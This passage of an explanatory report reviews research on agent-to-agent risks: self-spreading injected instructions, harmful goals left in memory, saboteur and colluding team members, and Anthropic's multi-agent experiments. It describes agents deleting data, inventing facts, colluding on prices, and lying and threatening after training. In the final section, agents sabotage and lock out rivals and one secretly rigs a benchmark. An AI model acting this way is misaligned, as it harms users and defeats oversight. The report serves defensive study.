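| In the file that the software loads into its system prompt | 55% | About 1.8 |
| In another file | 17% | About 5.9 |

Agents that had saved the message somewhere other than their standing instructions often never mentioned it to their next partner. A deployer could therefore reduce this kind of spread by preventing agents from editing those instructions. Giving agents tasks also helped, mostly because busy agents forgot to pass the message on.

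The strongest defence was adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' standing instructions. This completely stopped all four self-spreading instructions. The researchers then evolved new versions to get past warned agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, but after 15 generations and more than 150 attempts, none had spread beyond the first partner. In many of the earlier tests, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the instruction.

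These results are encouraging, but the warning may also make agents refuse legitimate requests. It tells them not to comply when someone asks them to do something and pass it on, which is also what a planner does when it delegates a job. The general safety instructions tested by Peigné and colleagues reduced the acceptance of harmless requests by 30% to 40%. A more specific warning may cause fewer refusals, but a deployer would need to measure that on the team's ordinary tasks.

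More capable models also weren't always more resistant. In the chain experiment, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Sonnet, but the team tried to breed instructions specifically against Sonnet and failed.

### Agents outside the simulation

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for such spread outside the lab, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They searched 1.4 million posts made up to 18 March 2026. After removing a large spam campaign, they found about 2,000 posts in which roughly 400 accounts tried to start something like a mind virus.

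Most of the apparent outbreaks came from a few accounts that posted over and over. In the most prominent one, posts invited agents to write in a particular forum and to include the full invitation in all their future posts. Seven accounts that posted in sync produced most of the traffic. Some other agents followed the instruction, but the posts stopped soon after those seven accounts did, so there was no sign that the other agents had passed it on. An invented religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer, possibly because people found it funny and spread it themselves.

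The researchers also built their own copy of Moltbook and failed to breed a message that spread through it by persuasion. Agents were more suspicious of social media posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the instruction. The researchers had moderate success only when they combined the message with ordinary malware, a script that overwrote the reading agent's standing instructions.

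Moltbook's agents were mostly strangers. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study, examined agents closer to office assistants, with email accounts, chat and persistent memory. Researchers interacted with them for two weeks, both as ordinary users and as attackers, and documented failures that included unsafe practices passing from one agent to another. Because the study consists of individual cases, it supports the possibility of spread in such a setting but can't be used to estimate p.

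### Bias without an instruction

A warning against copied instructions works only if there is an instruction to recognise. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested a form of transmission without one. Language models can associate a three-digit number with an unrelated concept, such as a particular animal, for reasons that aren't fully understood. The researchers told the first of six agents to love a certain number and share that preference. Each agent then talked to the next, and afterwards the researchers asked all six for their favourite animal.

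The agents chose the associated animal more often, even though the analysis excluded the rare conversations that named it. Averaged over ten numbers linked to lions, the first agent chose lions about 20 times as often as after conversations about random numbers, and the sixth about twice as often. The effect at the sixth agent was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals tested.

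The researchers also looked for numbers that made agents less truthful, using a quiz about common misconceptions and a chain of three agents. The third agent answered 73.8% of questions correctly after conversations about "deceitful" numbers and 74.2% after "truthful" ones. Without any such conversation, the model scored 78.7%. Talking about numbers therefore lowered accuracy more than the choice of number did. The version of *Thought Virus* listed for ICML, a machine-learning conference, replaces "viral misalignment" in the title with "subliminal biases", a term that suits these results better.

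The experiment has other limits as an attack. The main results come from a small 2024 model. The link between a number and an animal is specific to each model, so a team that used different models would probably block much of the transmission. Only the animal is hidden, so a person reading the messages would still notice an agent that kept praising a number.

### How easy is it to stop?

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) contrasts the two papers. He reads Papadopoulos and colleagues as finding that the risk is currently easy to mitigate, but considers the subliminal route much harder to filter or monitor. He also suggests that the first result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would spread among real agents.

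The findings are compatible. In the first study, messages soon died out unless they explicitly asked to be reproduced, which made them easy for a warned agent to recognise. In the second, the influence was hard to recognise but changed the third agent's truthfulness by less than half a percentage point. Nobody has yet shown a message that is as strong as those in the first study and as hard to recognise as the influence in the second. Papadopoulos and colleagues are right to call the present danger limited, though their evidence covers only the messages that their breeding method could find, and that method tended to produce explicit ones.

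Agents can also influence each other without a self-copying message. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, took their peers' behavior as a reason to continue. A warning about mind viruses wouldn't obviously apply to this kind of influence.

### A goal left in memory

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, studied a case between a blatant instruction and a hidden bias. An agent has a harmful goal but lacks the permission to carry it out, so it leaves a note for a later agent. In one scenario, the first agent's goal is to delete a folder, but it has only read access. A second agent, with normal instructions and an unrelated job, finds the note and deletes the team's only copy of its operating guides.

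No attacker plants the note, and it doesn't have to contain an instruction to copy it. It can cause harm even if its reproduction number is well below 1, because it only has to reach one successor with the right permission.

The researchers tested 20 scenarios with 11 models. Since current models don't generally pursue such goals, they gave the first agent one in its system prompt. The later agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the prompt stated it outright, and in 18% when the prompt described only what the first agent cared about. The 58% figure is weak evidence of how agents would behave unprompted, because some of those prompts also hinted that the goal should carry over to later sessions. Still, both results show that an agent with ordinary instructions will often act on a harmful note it finds in its memory. Some goals persisted through 100 sessions of unrelated work.

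Defences helped less here than against mind viruses. Across 156 pairings of model and scenario, the goal succeeded in 71% of runs without a defence and in 34% when another language model checked the memory. With the memory tool removed, the goal still succeeded in 11% of runs because the agents wrote it into ordinary files instead, which they did in 74% of sessions.

Until recently, deployers had no standard way to test for this. Chu surveyed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. Das and colleagues have published their scenarios, which a deployer could adapt. For the office team, the test would have to include the shared folder. The folder works as memory even if nobody calls it that, because a quotation saved there on Monday can reach the planner on Friday.

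## One faulty or dishonest member in a problem-solving group

When a group of agents reaches its answer by voting, debating or reviewing one another's work, one bad member can change the result without persuading anyone, because the group combines that member's answer with the others'. A planted instruction, by contrast, spreads only if other agents accept it.

### A vote among five

Suppose five agents vote on whether a supplier is genuine. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has probability

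10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942.

If one member of a five-agent group always votes wrongly, at least three of the other four have to be right for the majority to be right. When each of those four is independently right 80% of the time, this happens in 81.9% of cases (4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴), so the group is hardly better than a single agent.

The honest members may also make the same mistakes as each other. In the middle column of this table, they all give the same answer on half of the questions and vote independently on the rest.

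| Group | Independent errors | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five honest members | 94.2% | 87.1% | 80% |
| Four honest, one always wrong | 81.9% | 81.0% | 80% |
| Three honest, two always wrong | 51.2% | 65.6% | 80% |

If the honest members all make the same errors, they vote the same way and a dishonest minority can't outvote them, but the group is no more accurate than one member. Voting improves accuracy most when members make errors independently, which is also when a single dishonest vote reduces accuracy most.

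*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) expresses the loss from shared errors as an effective number of voters,

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of agents and ρ the correlation between any two votes, from 0 for independent votes to 1 for identical ones. The middle column has ρ = 0.5, so its five honest agents are worth about 1.7 independent ones. A thousand would be worth about 2. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) therefore recommends examining the reasoning behind the answers instead of only counting them.

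Language models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. If 15 voters were each right only 70% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 95% of the time.

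Using better models doesn't remove the problem of correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture.

Voting works better when there are many ways to be wrong. If five agents calculate a delivery cost and two get it right while three make different mistakes, the correct figure still has the most votes. Voting loses this advantage on a yes-or-no question, or when all the agents read the same false page and repeat its number.

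### A faulty member in six existing teams

Most teams both divide the work and pool answers. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent faulty in each of six existing teams, which ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation, and judging which of two texts was better.

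Two methods introduced the faults. AutoTransform rewrites an agent's instructions so that it keeps doing its job but adds errors that are hard to notice. AutoInject instead changes the agent's messages before they reach the other agents, by default putting errors into a fifth of the lines of every message.

| Structure | Teams | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: a higher-level agent sees the work of several others | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |
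| Flat: agents discuss as equals | Camel, SPP | 10.5% |
| Linear: each agent passes its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |

The ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives losses of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical teams, which don't match the 5.5%.

Huang and colleagues recommend hierarchical teams, but their comparison tests redundancy as much as hierarchy. In MAD, one of the hierarchical teams, two debaters answer the same question and a judge decides between them. The faulty member was a debater, so the judge always had another answer to choose from. In the linear teams, the faulty member wrote the code, and no other agent wrote a second version. The tasks also differed. Both hierarchical teams did all four tasks, while one team in each of the other groups only wrote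 code, the task on which faults did the most damage.

The faulty agent's role also mattered. The researchers tested this in two teams, and both scored lower on programming when the faulty agent assigned the work than when it was a worker. Camel scored 25.3 instead of 29.3, and MetaGPT scored 22.0 instead of 26.8.

Some of the added errors improved the results. When one agent noticed an obvious planted bug and asked for a correction, the programmer sometimes also fixed an older bug. Subtle errors were more harmful, and a confident remark could hide them. In one example, a reviewer found a bug, then accepted the same faulty code once it included a comment that the bug was fixed.

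Huang and colleagues tried two repairs. The "Challenger" adds permission to question other agents' work to every agent's instructions. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects it before delivery. These are the programming scores of Self-collaboration, a team of three:

| | No repair | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
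| Faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The best result recovered 96.4% of the loss. Telling agents that they may object takes little effort and produced most of the recovery by itself. Using the Inspector requires more caution, because an agent that can rewrite every message is also the most useful one for an attacker to control, and the researchers didn't test a faulty Inspector.

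### Compromised, contradictory and colluding members

Those faults only made the work worse. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies members that sabotage the task or try to take a harmful action. The benchmark tests ten models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, using 300 attacks on teams of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news.

The attacks from inside added malicious instructions to the system prompts of one or more agents. A compromised agent might give false answers or misuse its tools. Two contradictory agents with similar jobs disagree on purpose to derail the task, while colluding agents work towards a shared harmful goal. The table also includes ordinary prompt injection through tools and outside sources. The percentages are averages over the ten models, calculated from the published results.

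| Attack | Central orchestrator (Magentic-One) | Fixed rotation | Agents choose who acts next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised agent | 43.6% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Contradictory agents | 9.8% | 23.2% | 14.4% |
| Colluding agents | 4.2% | 13.0% | 2.8% |
| Injection through tools or outside sources | 27.4% | 56.4% | 51.8% |

Attacks by a single compromised agent succeeded almost half the time. Collusion looks much less dangerous, partly because the benchmark counted an attack as unsuccessful if one colluder completed its harmful task but the other failed, which happened in several cases.

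The teams also almost never refused these attacks. In one case, an agent recognised that a request to delete all quiz records might be malicious but deleted them anyway. Nearly every unsuccessful attempt was categorised as one where the system tried to complete the task and failed. The low percentages may therefore reflect the models' limited ability more than their safety, and a more capable model might complete more of the attacks.

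### Members who hide their intent

A careful saboteur gives the others less to notice. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, placed one such agent in teams running on GPT-4o-mini. It stayed polite and in its role while following one of four strategies:

- arguing for an answer that is defensible but worse than the best one;
- presenting an invented fact as common knowledge;
- gradually moving the discussion to a slightly different problem;
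- slowing the group down with needless detail.

The researchers used 100 questions from each of six datasets, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and biographies. They compared three kinds of team: one with a coordinator, one of equals that votes, and a layered one in which an analyst divides the problem, specialists solve the parts and a validator checks them. The table shows average accuracy across the six datasets, calculated from the published results.

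| Team | No attack | Worse answer | Invented fact | Shifted problem | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals | 75.8% | 67.2% | 57.0% | 64.2% | 74.5% |
| Coordinator | 70.7% | 61.7% | 61.3% | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Layered | 75.8% | 67.2% | 63.7% | 64.5% | 74.7% |

Invented facts did the most damage in the team of equals, where programming accuracy fell from 84% to 55%. Delay hardly affected accuracy but greatly increased token use, by 68% on one set of general-knowledge questions in the same team. A firm that checks only whether its team's answers are right would miss the delay attack until it was billed for the extra tokens.

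When the saboteur shifted the problem in a programming discussion among equals, accuracy fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six, so adding members didn't dilute the saboteur's influence. In a simple vote, more honest members would have made one bad vote less important, but in a discussion they hear the saboteur before they decide, so their errors are no longer independent. Team size alone may explain part of the decline, but accuracy also fell when a team of three talked for more rounds.

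Xie and colleagues built a detector called AgentXposed to find the saboteur. It scores each agent's messages on six personality traits, including honesty, and watches for changes. It then questions the agents with a method adapted from police interrogation. Depending on the strategy and the team, it caught between 56% and 78% of the hidden saboteurs, and between 75% and 84% of its accusations were correct. Delay was the hardest strategy to detect. The detector did much better against agents that stated false facts without disguise, catching up to 95% of them.

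The best result corresponds to catching 62 of 80 saboteurs and wrongly accusing 12 honest agents. Most real teams usually have no saboteur, so a much larger share of accusations would be false in daily use.

Removing the accused agent raised accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several settings, but reduced it in programming, where the team apparently needed all its members. Reminding the agent of its role and task, instead of removing it, raised accuracy in programming by two to four points. If the five voters expel the member that always votes wrongly and settle ties by a coin toss, they are right in 89.6% of cases. This is better than the 81.9% they achieve with that member, but having one fewer voter still leaves them below the 94.2% of five honest members.

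### Honest errors in a chain

Later agents can build on a member's mistake even when that member is honest. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studied a chain in which a planner proposes an answer, an executor sees the proposal and solves the problem, and a critic reviews the result. The study recorded the answer after every stage for three sets of multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in different orders.

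On a set of exam questions, the planner was wrong 7% of the time when it was Gemini and 40% when it was GPT-4o. Later agents corrected many of these errors. In the two chains with GPT-4o as planner, 213 of its 526 answers were wrong, but only 84 of the final answers were. Of the 263 final answers from each chain, 60 were wrong when GPT-4o also served as executor and critic, and 24 were wrong when Claude was the executor and Gemini the critic. The chain with all three models was right 90.9% of the time, slightly less than the 92.4% Gemini achieved alone.

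In the paper's best-known result, a structured handoff, which checks each answer and passes it on in a fixed format, raised the accuracy of three copies of Claude on programming questions from 61.4% to 97.6%. But when Claude was the planner in a structured chain, it was already right on 96% of these questions before any other agent had seen its answer. Most of the gain therefore came from how the first agent worked or answered, and little from catching errors between agents. On logic questions, the structured handoff raised accuracy by at most seven percentage points.

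Barrak also describes Gemini as a weak corrector because it repaired errors in only 1.3% of cases as executor, compared with 10% for Claude. But Gemini never followed GPT-4o in that role, so it had fewer errors to repair. The later agents rarely made a correct answer wrong, with the highest rate being 1.9%, for Claude as critic.

Recording each stage helps a deployer find where an error began, but Barrak could assign blame only because he knew the correct answers. The office firm doesn't already know the correct price of a chair, so it would need another way to check, such as opening the supplier's page again.

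### Why the classical guarantees don't carry over

Computer scientists have studied networks with unreliable members since around 1980. They call a member Byzantine if it can behave in any way, including lying to others. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. In the classical setting, honest members can always reach agreement if fewer than a third of the members are Byzantine, so a group of four can tolerate one Byzantine member and a group of seven can tolerate two.

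This guarantee holds only if the number of faulty members is limited. According to Chu, the standard model treats that number as fixed and known, but in an agent team it can rise during a job as an infection spreads. If one planted text fools all three readers in the office team, most of the team's members are compromised, and no voting rule that treats members equally can protect the team.

Classical methods also depend on telling correct behavior from faulty behavior. An ordinary program that follows the rules gives a predictable result, so others can check it. Honest language models may give different answers to the same question, and even a single model may change its answer on a second try. How strange or fluent an answer sounds is therefore only weak evidence of whether the model is faulty or honest.

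Even a perfect agreement protocol ensures only that honest members settle on the same value. That value may still be wrong, for example if they all read the same incorrect price on a web page.

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether agents can reach agreement by themselves. Each group had to settle on one of the numbers its members started with, and no member had a preference. The agents used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. With no traitor present, only 41.6% of runs ended in valid agreement within 50 rounds. The rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Merely warning the larger model that traitors might be present reduced its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

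Adding traitors made agreement even rarer, but the groups usually ran out of time and seldom settled on a bad value. However, the traitors' instructions were to prevent agreement, so the experiment doesn't show how well a group would resist a traitor trying to get a particular number chosen, and a fraudulent purchase costs the firm more than a stalled one. For a task this simple, a few lines of ordinary code could collect the numbers and pick one every time, which is a good reason to have code count the votes instead of the agents.

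*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that language-model agents treat false messages more sceptically than traditional software agents do. It describes a voting method, weighted by each agent's confidence, that works even when six of seven members (85.7%) are faulty. This doesn't contradict the one-third limit, because an agent that can solve the problem itself doesn't have to rely on its peers. But *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) argues that the method assumes faulty agents report their confidence honestly, and proposes that the receiver judge each message instead. This removes an easy way to cheat, but the receiver still needs enough knowledge to recognise a false answer.

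### Is a central orchestrator safer?

The most frequently cited evidence for a central orchestrator is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT (2025). They compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and structure, giving each the same computing budget. They report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for agents that discuss as equals and 4.4 times for centrally coordinated agents.

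These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the logs, and don't count wrong answers. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Independent agents completed 37.0% of tasks on average and a single agent 46.6%, so their failure rate was 1.18 times as high. The independent teams were also a weak baseline, because the program that combined their answers joined them without comparing them or taking a vote. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification had no significant effect on performance.

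On a web-browsing test, teams with central coordination performed almost the same as a single agent, while a team of equals did 9.2% better. Central coordination did best in financial analysis, improving performance by 80.8%, but it halved performance on a planning game in which each step depended on the last. Nobody planted a faulty member in any of these runs, so they show how structure affects honest mistakes but not how it affects sabotage.

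Experiments with planted faults give some support for using an orchestrator. In tests by Kavathekar and colleagues, an orchestrator halved the success rate of prompt injection compared with a fixed rotation. Its advantage of four percentage points against one compromised agent was too small to be convincing. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, the team with a coordinator lost the least accuracy, an average of 6.3 points across the four strategies, compared with 10.1 for the team of equals. But it was also less accurate before the attacks. Under attack, it was right 64.4% of the time and the team of equals 65.7%, so switching to a coordinator would not have given a firm more correct answers.

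An orchestrator can filter errors, but its own failure affects the whole team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false report reaches the team in 10% of jobs and the orchestrator catches 80% of them, so that 2% get through. The orchestrator then makes the team safer only if it introduces failures of its own in fewer than about 8% of jobs. The same comparison applies to any central checker. The results from Huang and colleagues suggest that a fault at the top is worse than one lower down. The Cornell Tech attacks got orchestrators to act on false reports without compromising the orchestrators themselves.

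To filter out false reports, the orchestrator also needs something to compare them with. MAD's judge saw two answers to the same question, but the office planner has only browser agent 1's report of the prices behind the firm's logins. Adding agents won't help the planner detect a false report of those prices unless one of them can check the same account. Anthropic has tested groups in this position, with a lying scout and with private information.

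## Anthropic's experiments with groups of Claude agents

An orchestrator that gets a fact from only one agent has to decide how much to trust it. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested this decision in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), both with a source that lies and with groups in which each member knows something the others don't. The team also studied copies of one model that all make the same choice, and agents whose instructions conflict.

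The experiments covered several Claude models, though not every test included every model. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were the oldest, and Mythos 5, from June 2026, was the most capable.

### One scout lies

In the first test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions about things it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts. Each scout reported on some of the facts, such as one route's speed, and their reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

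The overlap lets the listener detect lies. A contradiction between two scouts shows only that one of them is wrong, but if only one scout lies, a scout contradicted by two others must be the liar. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules: one averages all the reports, and the other ignores the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it.

As the bad scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models came closer to the second rule, and the models ranked in the same order in every scenario.

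A real attacker would be harder to catch than this scout, because an attacker can report honestly until the one payment that matters. The second rule also works only if the other scouts are honest and have separate sources. Suppose a supplier's website shows a false price and its quotation shows the true one. Both browser agents would report the false price, and the rule would exclude the document agent, the only member that reported the true price.

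### Facts that only one member holds

The second test penalises the opposite mistake. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as job candidates, investments or properties. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that favoured the better one. Psychologists call this setup a hidden profile.

Suppose four agents are comparing two chair suppliers. All of them know the same three points in favour of supplier A, and each also knows one point in favour of supplier B that the others don't. Each agent therefore knows three points for A and only one for B. Together they know four points for B and three for A, but the group finds this out only if the agents mention their private points and the others take them seriously.

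After a discussion, the agents voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often the better option won a majority.

| | Better option won |
|---|---|
| Groups of Mythos 5 agents | About 85% |
| Groups of the other models | 17% to 36% |
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |

The last row shows that the facts were sufficient and the models could interpret them, so the failure was in how the agents exchanged information. Some groups did worse than chance. If four agents each vote by tossing a coin, at least three pick the better option in 5 of 16 cases, or 31%. Where the rate was 17%, the discussion was reliably leading the agents to the wrong answer.

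Human groups fail in a similar way. They talk mostly about what everybody already knows, and people who know something the others don't either keep quiet or give up once a consensus has formed. For a deployer, the simplest remedy is to avoid splitting up the information. If one agent can read all the quotations for the chairs, dividing them between four agents and holding a vote makes the decision worse.

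### Why more or less trust doesn't solve both

The two tests look much the same to the agent that receives the message, because in both, one member contradicts what the others seem to know. The agent should discount that member in the first test but listen to it in the second.

Suppose that in 100 jobs, a member of the office team reports something that conflicts with everything else the planner has heard. In 30 of the jobs the report is false, and in 70 it is a true fact that only this member could know. If the planner believes such reports with probability t, regardless of the circumstances, the expected number of mistakes is

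30t + 70(1 − t) = 70 − 40t.

A planner that always believes the member makes 30 mistakes, one that never does makes 70, and any level of trust in between gives a total between those two. With more trust, the planner rejects fewer true reports but accepts more false ones. To get below 30 mistakes, it needs evidence that separates the false reports from the true ones. If reopening the supplier's page exposed 80% of the false reports and wrongly discredited 10% of the true ones, the planner would accept 6 false reports and reject 7 true ones, for a total of 13 mistakes.

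Anthropic points out that people don't have a single level of trust either. Courts discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness, and people who lie risk their reputations. Agents have no reputation to lose, and their colleagues don't remember what they said last time. A team's designer could partly make up for this by recording how often each member's reports were right, although a new prompt injection can make even a member with a perfect record lie.

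Training a model to be warier can also have side effects. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by other agents, the model lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition between agents. Anthropic attributed this behavior to the combination of that training and some training on business tasks, and the behavior disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

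Still, Mythos 5 did best in both tests. A model that was merely more trusting or more suspicious could not have done that, so Mythos 5 must have been better at telling when to trust.

### Copies that make the same choice

People in the same situation tend to do different things. Copies of one model with similar instructions often do the same thing, even when they have thousands of options. Anthropic gives several examples:

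- Thirty agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. If they had chosen independently among just 20 equally likely names, each name would have been picked once or twice.
- Agents in a writing workshop could write about anything. In several runs, more than one of them called its first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".
- When a group had to build something impressive, over half of the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own code. They could talk to each other, yet agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.
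- In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same moment.

These are anecdotes, and a duplicate name does little harm, but the same tendency can bring down a shared system, as the job queue shows. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. At that rate, a single program would need 22 hours to send 2.4 million requests, but thirty programs could do it in about 45 minutes.

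Each agent's choice made some sense for that agent and would have worked if the others had chosen differently. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents agree on rules, but adds that the forum's success would depend on the model and its instructions. Ordinary code can limit how often each agent asks, regardless of the model or its instructions.

Communication doesn't always help when the work can't be divided. In February 2026, Anthropic described a group of 16 Opus 4.6 agents building a compiler. The agents did well while there were many separate tests to fix. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one huge task, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

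This kind of correlated failure can happen without a planted instruction or any message between agents, and it also makes any vote among them less reliable. Anderson recommends always monitoring a group with a model different from those in it, ideally one from another family. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its tests, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. Such variation is likely among agents from different firms, but less likely within one firm's team.

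### Prices that match

Similar agents can also stop competing. Three to eight agents sold the same product in a Bertrand game, where buyers choose the cheapest seller. Each paid a wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximise its own profit. In theory, the sellers should undercut each other until the price is close to 10.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

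The sellers' incentives can sustain a price agreement. Suppose eight sellers hold the price at 14 and share the customers equally. A seller that drops to 13.99 takes the whole market for one round and earns nearly eight times its usual profit. If the others then cut their prices to cost, it earns nothing afterwards. Keeping to the agreement pays more if the game lasts more than about eight rounds. In a game that long, cheating pays only if an agent ignores the future or expects the others to cheat first, and copies of one model are in a good position to predict what the others will do.

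Anthropic then removed the private channel. The agents could see each other's prices on a public board, and they set matching prices, to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than a written agreement, because honest competitors with identical costs end up at the same price. The two cases differ in how far the price stays above cost, which the report doesn't give.

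A buyer can be misled even if its own agents work perfectly. If several suppliers let copies of the same model set their prices, one of the buyer's browser agents may find the same price on every site and report it as the going rate, and a second would confirm it.

### Finding flaws together and building a game

The report also contains evidence in favour of groups. Anthropic often looks for security flaws by giving many separate agents one piece of code each. For comparison, it gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same 15 open-source projects, and let them decide where to look. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new.

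| Claude Mythos Preview | Separate agents | Coordinated group |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |

The comparison overstates the group's advantage, because roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the core code, and the separate agents had been told to focus on the core code. Within the core code, the group found about 5 flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. A group of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws, so the choice of model mattered a great deal.

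Anthropic also calls the methods largely complementary, because only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The separate agents missed 254 of the flaws the group found, which supports this. But the group found more than half of the separate agents' 21 flaws, so running the separate agents as well added nine. The difference comes partly from where the agents looked and partly from how they worked. The agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw.

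Anderson warns that coordination may still help an attacker. Separate agents can find a flaw in one piece of code, but a real attack may combine flaws from several places, and many agents working at once can do more before defenders respond.

The agents in this search didn't depend on each other's work. To test agents that did, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 spend 12 hours building a fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Some groups organised themselves, some had fixed roles, and some had an agent as chief executive. The structure made little difference. All the games were bad, because they didn't run at human speed and their interfaces were incomprehensible.

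Anthropic measured cooperation by the share of proposed code changes that made it into the shared codebase, and by how much the agents worked on files that other agents had also written.

- Groups of 80 Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes. Few got in, because they conflicted with each other and the agents abandoned them.
- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by keeping to their own files.
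- Only Sonnet 5 did well on both measures.

When each agent works only on its own files, a faulty agent can do less damage, and many human teams divide work this way on purpose. It becomes a problem when the parts have to fit together, as they did in these games, which nobody could enjoy.

### Three agents, one program, three languages

In the last experiment, Anthropic started three copies of a model on separate machines and told each to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine. One was to write it in Go, another in Rust and the third in TypeScript, so no division of the work could have satisfied all three instructions. At first, none had any indication that the others existed. Each run lasted up to four hours, and there were 120 runs per model.

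All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, first by hand and then continuously with scripts. They locked each other out of the machine, and some disguised their code as a rival's or as harmless maintenance software. Anthropic describes the result as increasingly aggressive, self-replicating malware. No outsider had planted anything, and each agent was still working on the job its user had given it.

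Anthropic sorted the runs into four categories by outcome. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all the agents agreed on a solution. Runs in the fourth category never settled.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98%). Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or, in dozens of cases, were still unresolved when time ran out. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In a typical truce, the agents worked out that their instructions conflicted, removed their malicious code, apologised in notes to each other and asked for a human. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", referring to a hidden background program.

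The 98% figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force before giving the others their access back. On a real company's server, such a conflict could cause damage before access was restored.

A truce may also leave users without what they asked for. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over which language made the program fastest, and the losers gave up their assignments. The Rust agent had looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught doing so. If two departments of a firm gave their agents conflicting orders, the agents could settle the conflict themselves before either department knew about it. It would be better for the agents to stop and ask a person at the first sign of conflict than to fight or make a private deal.

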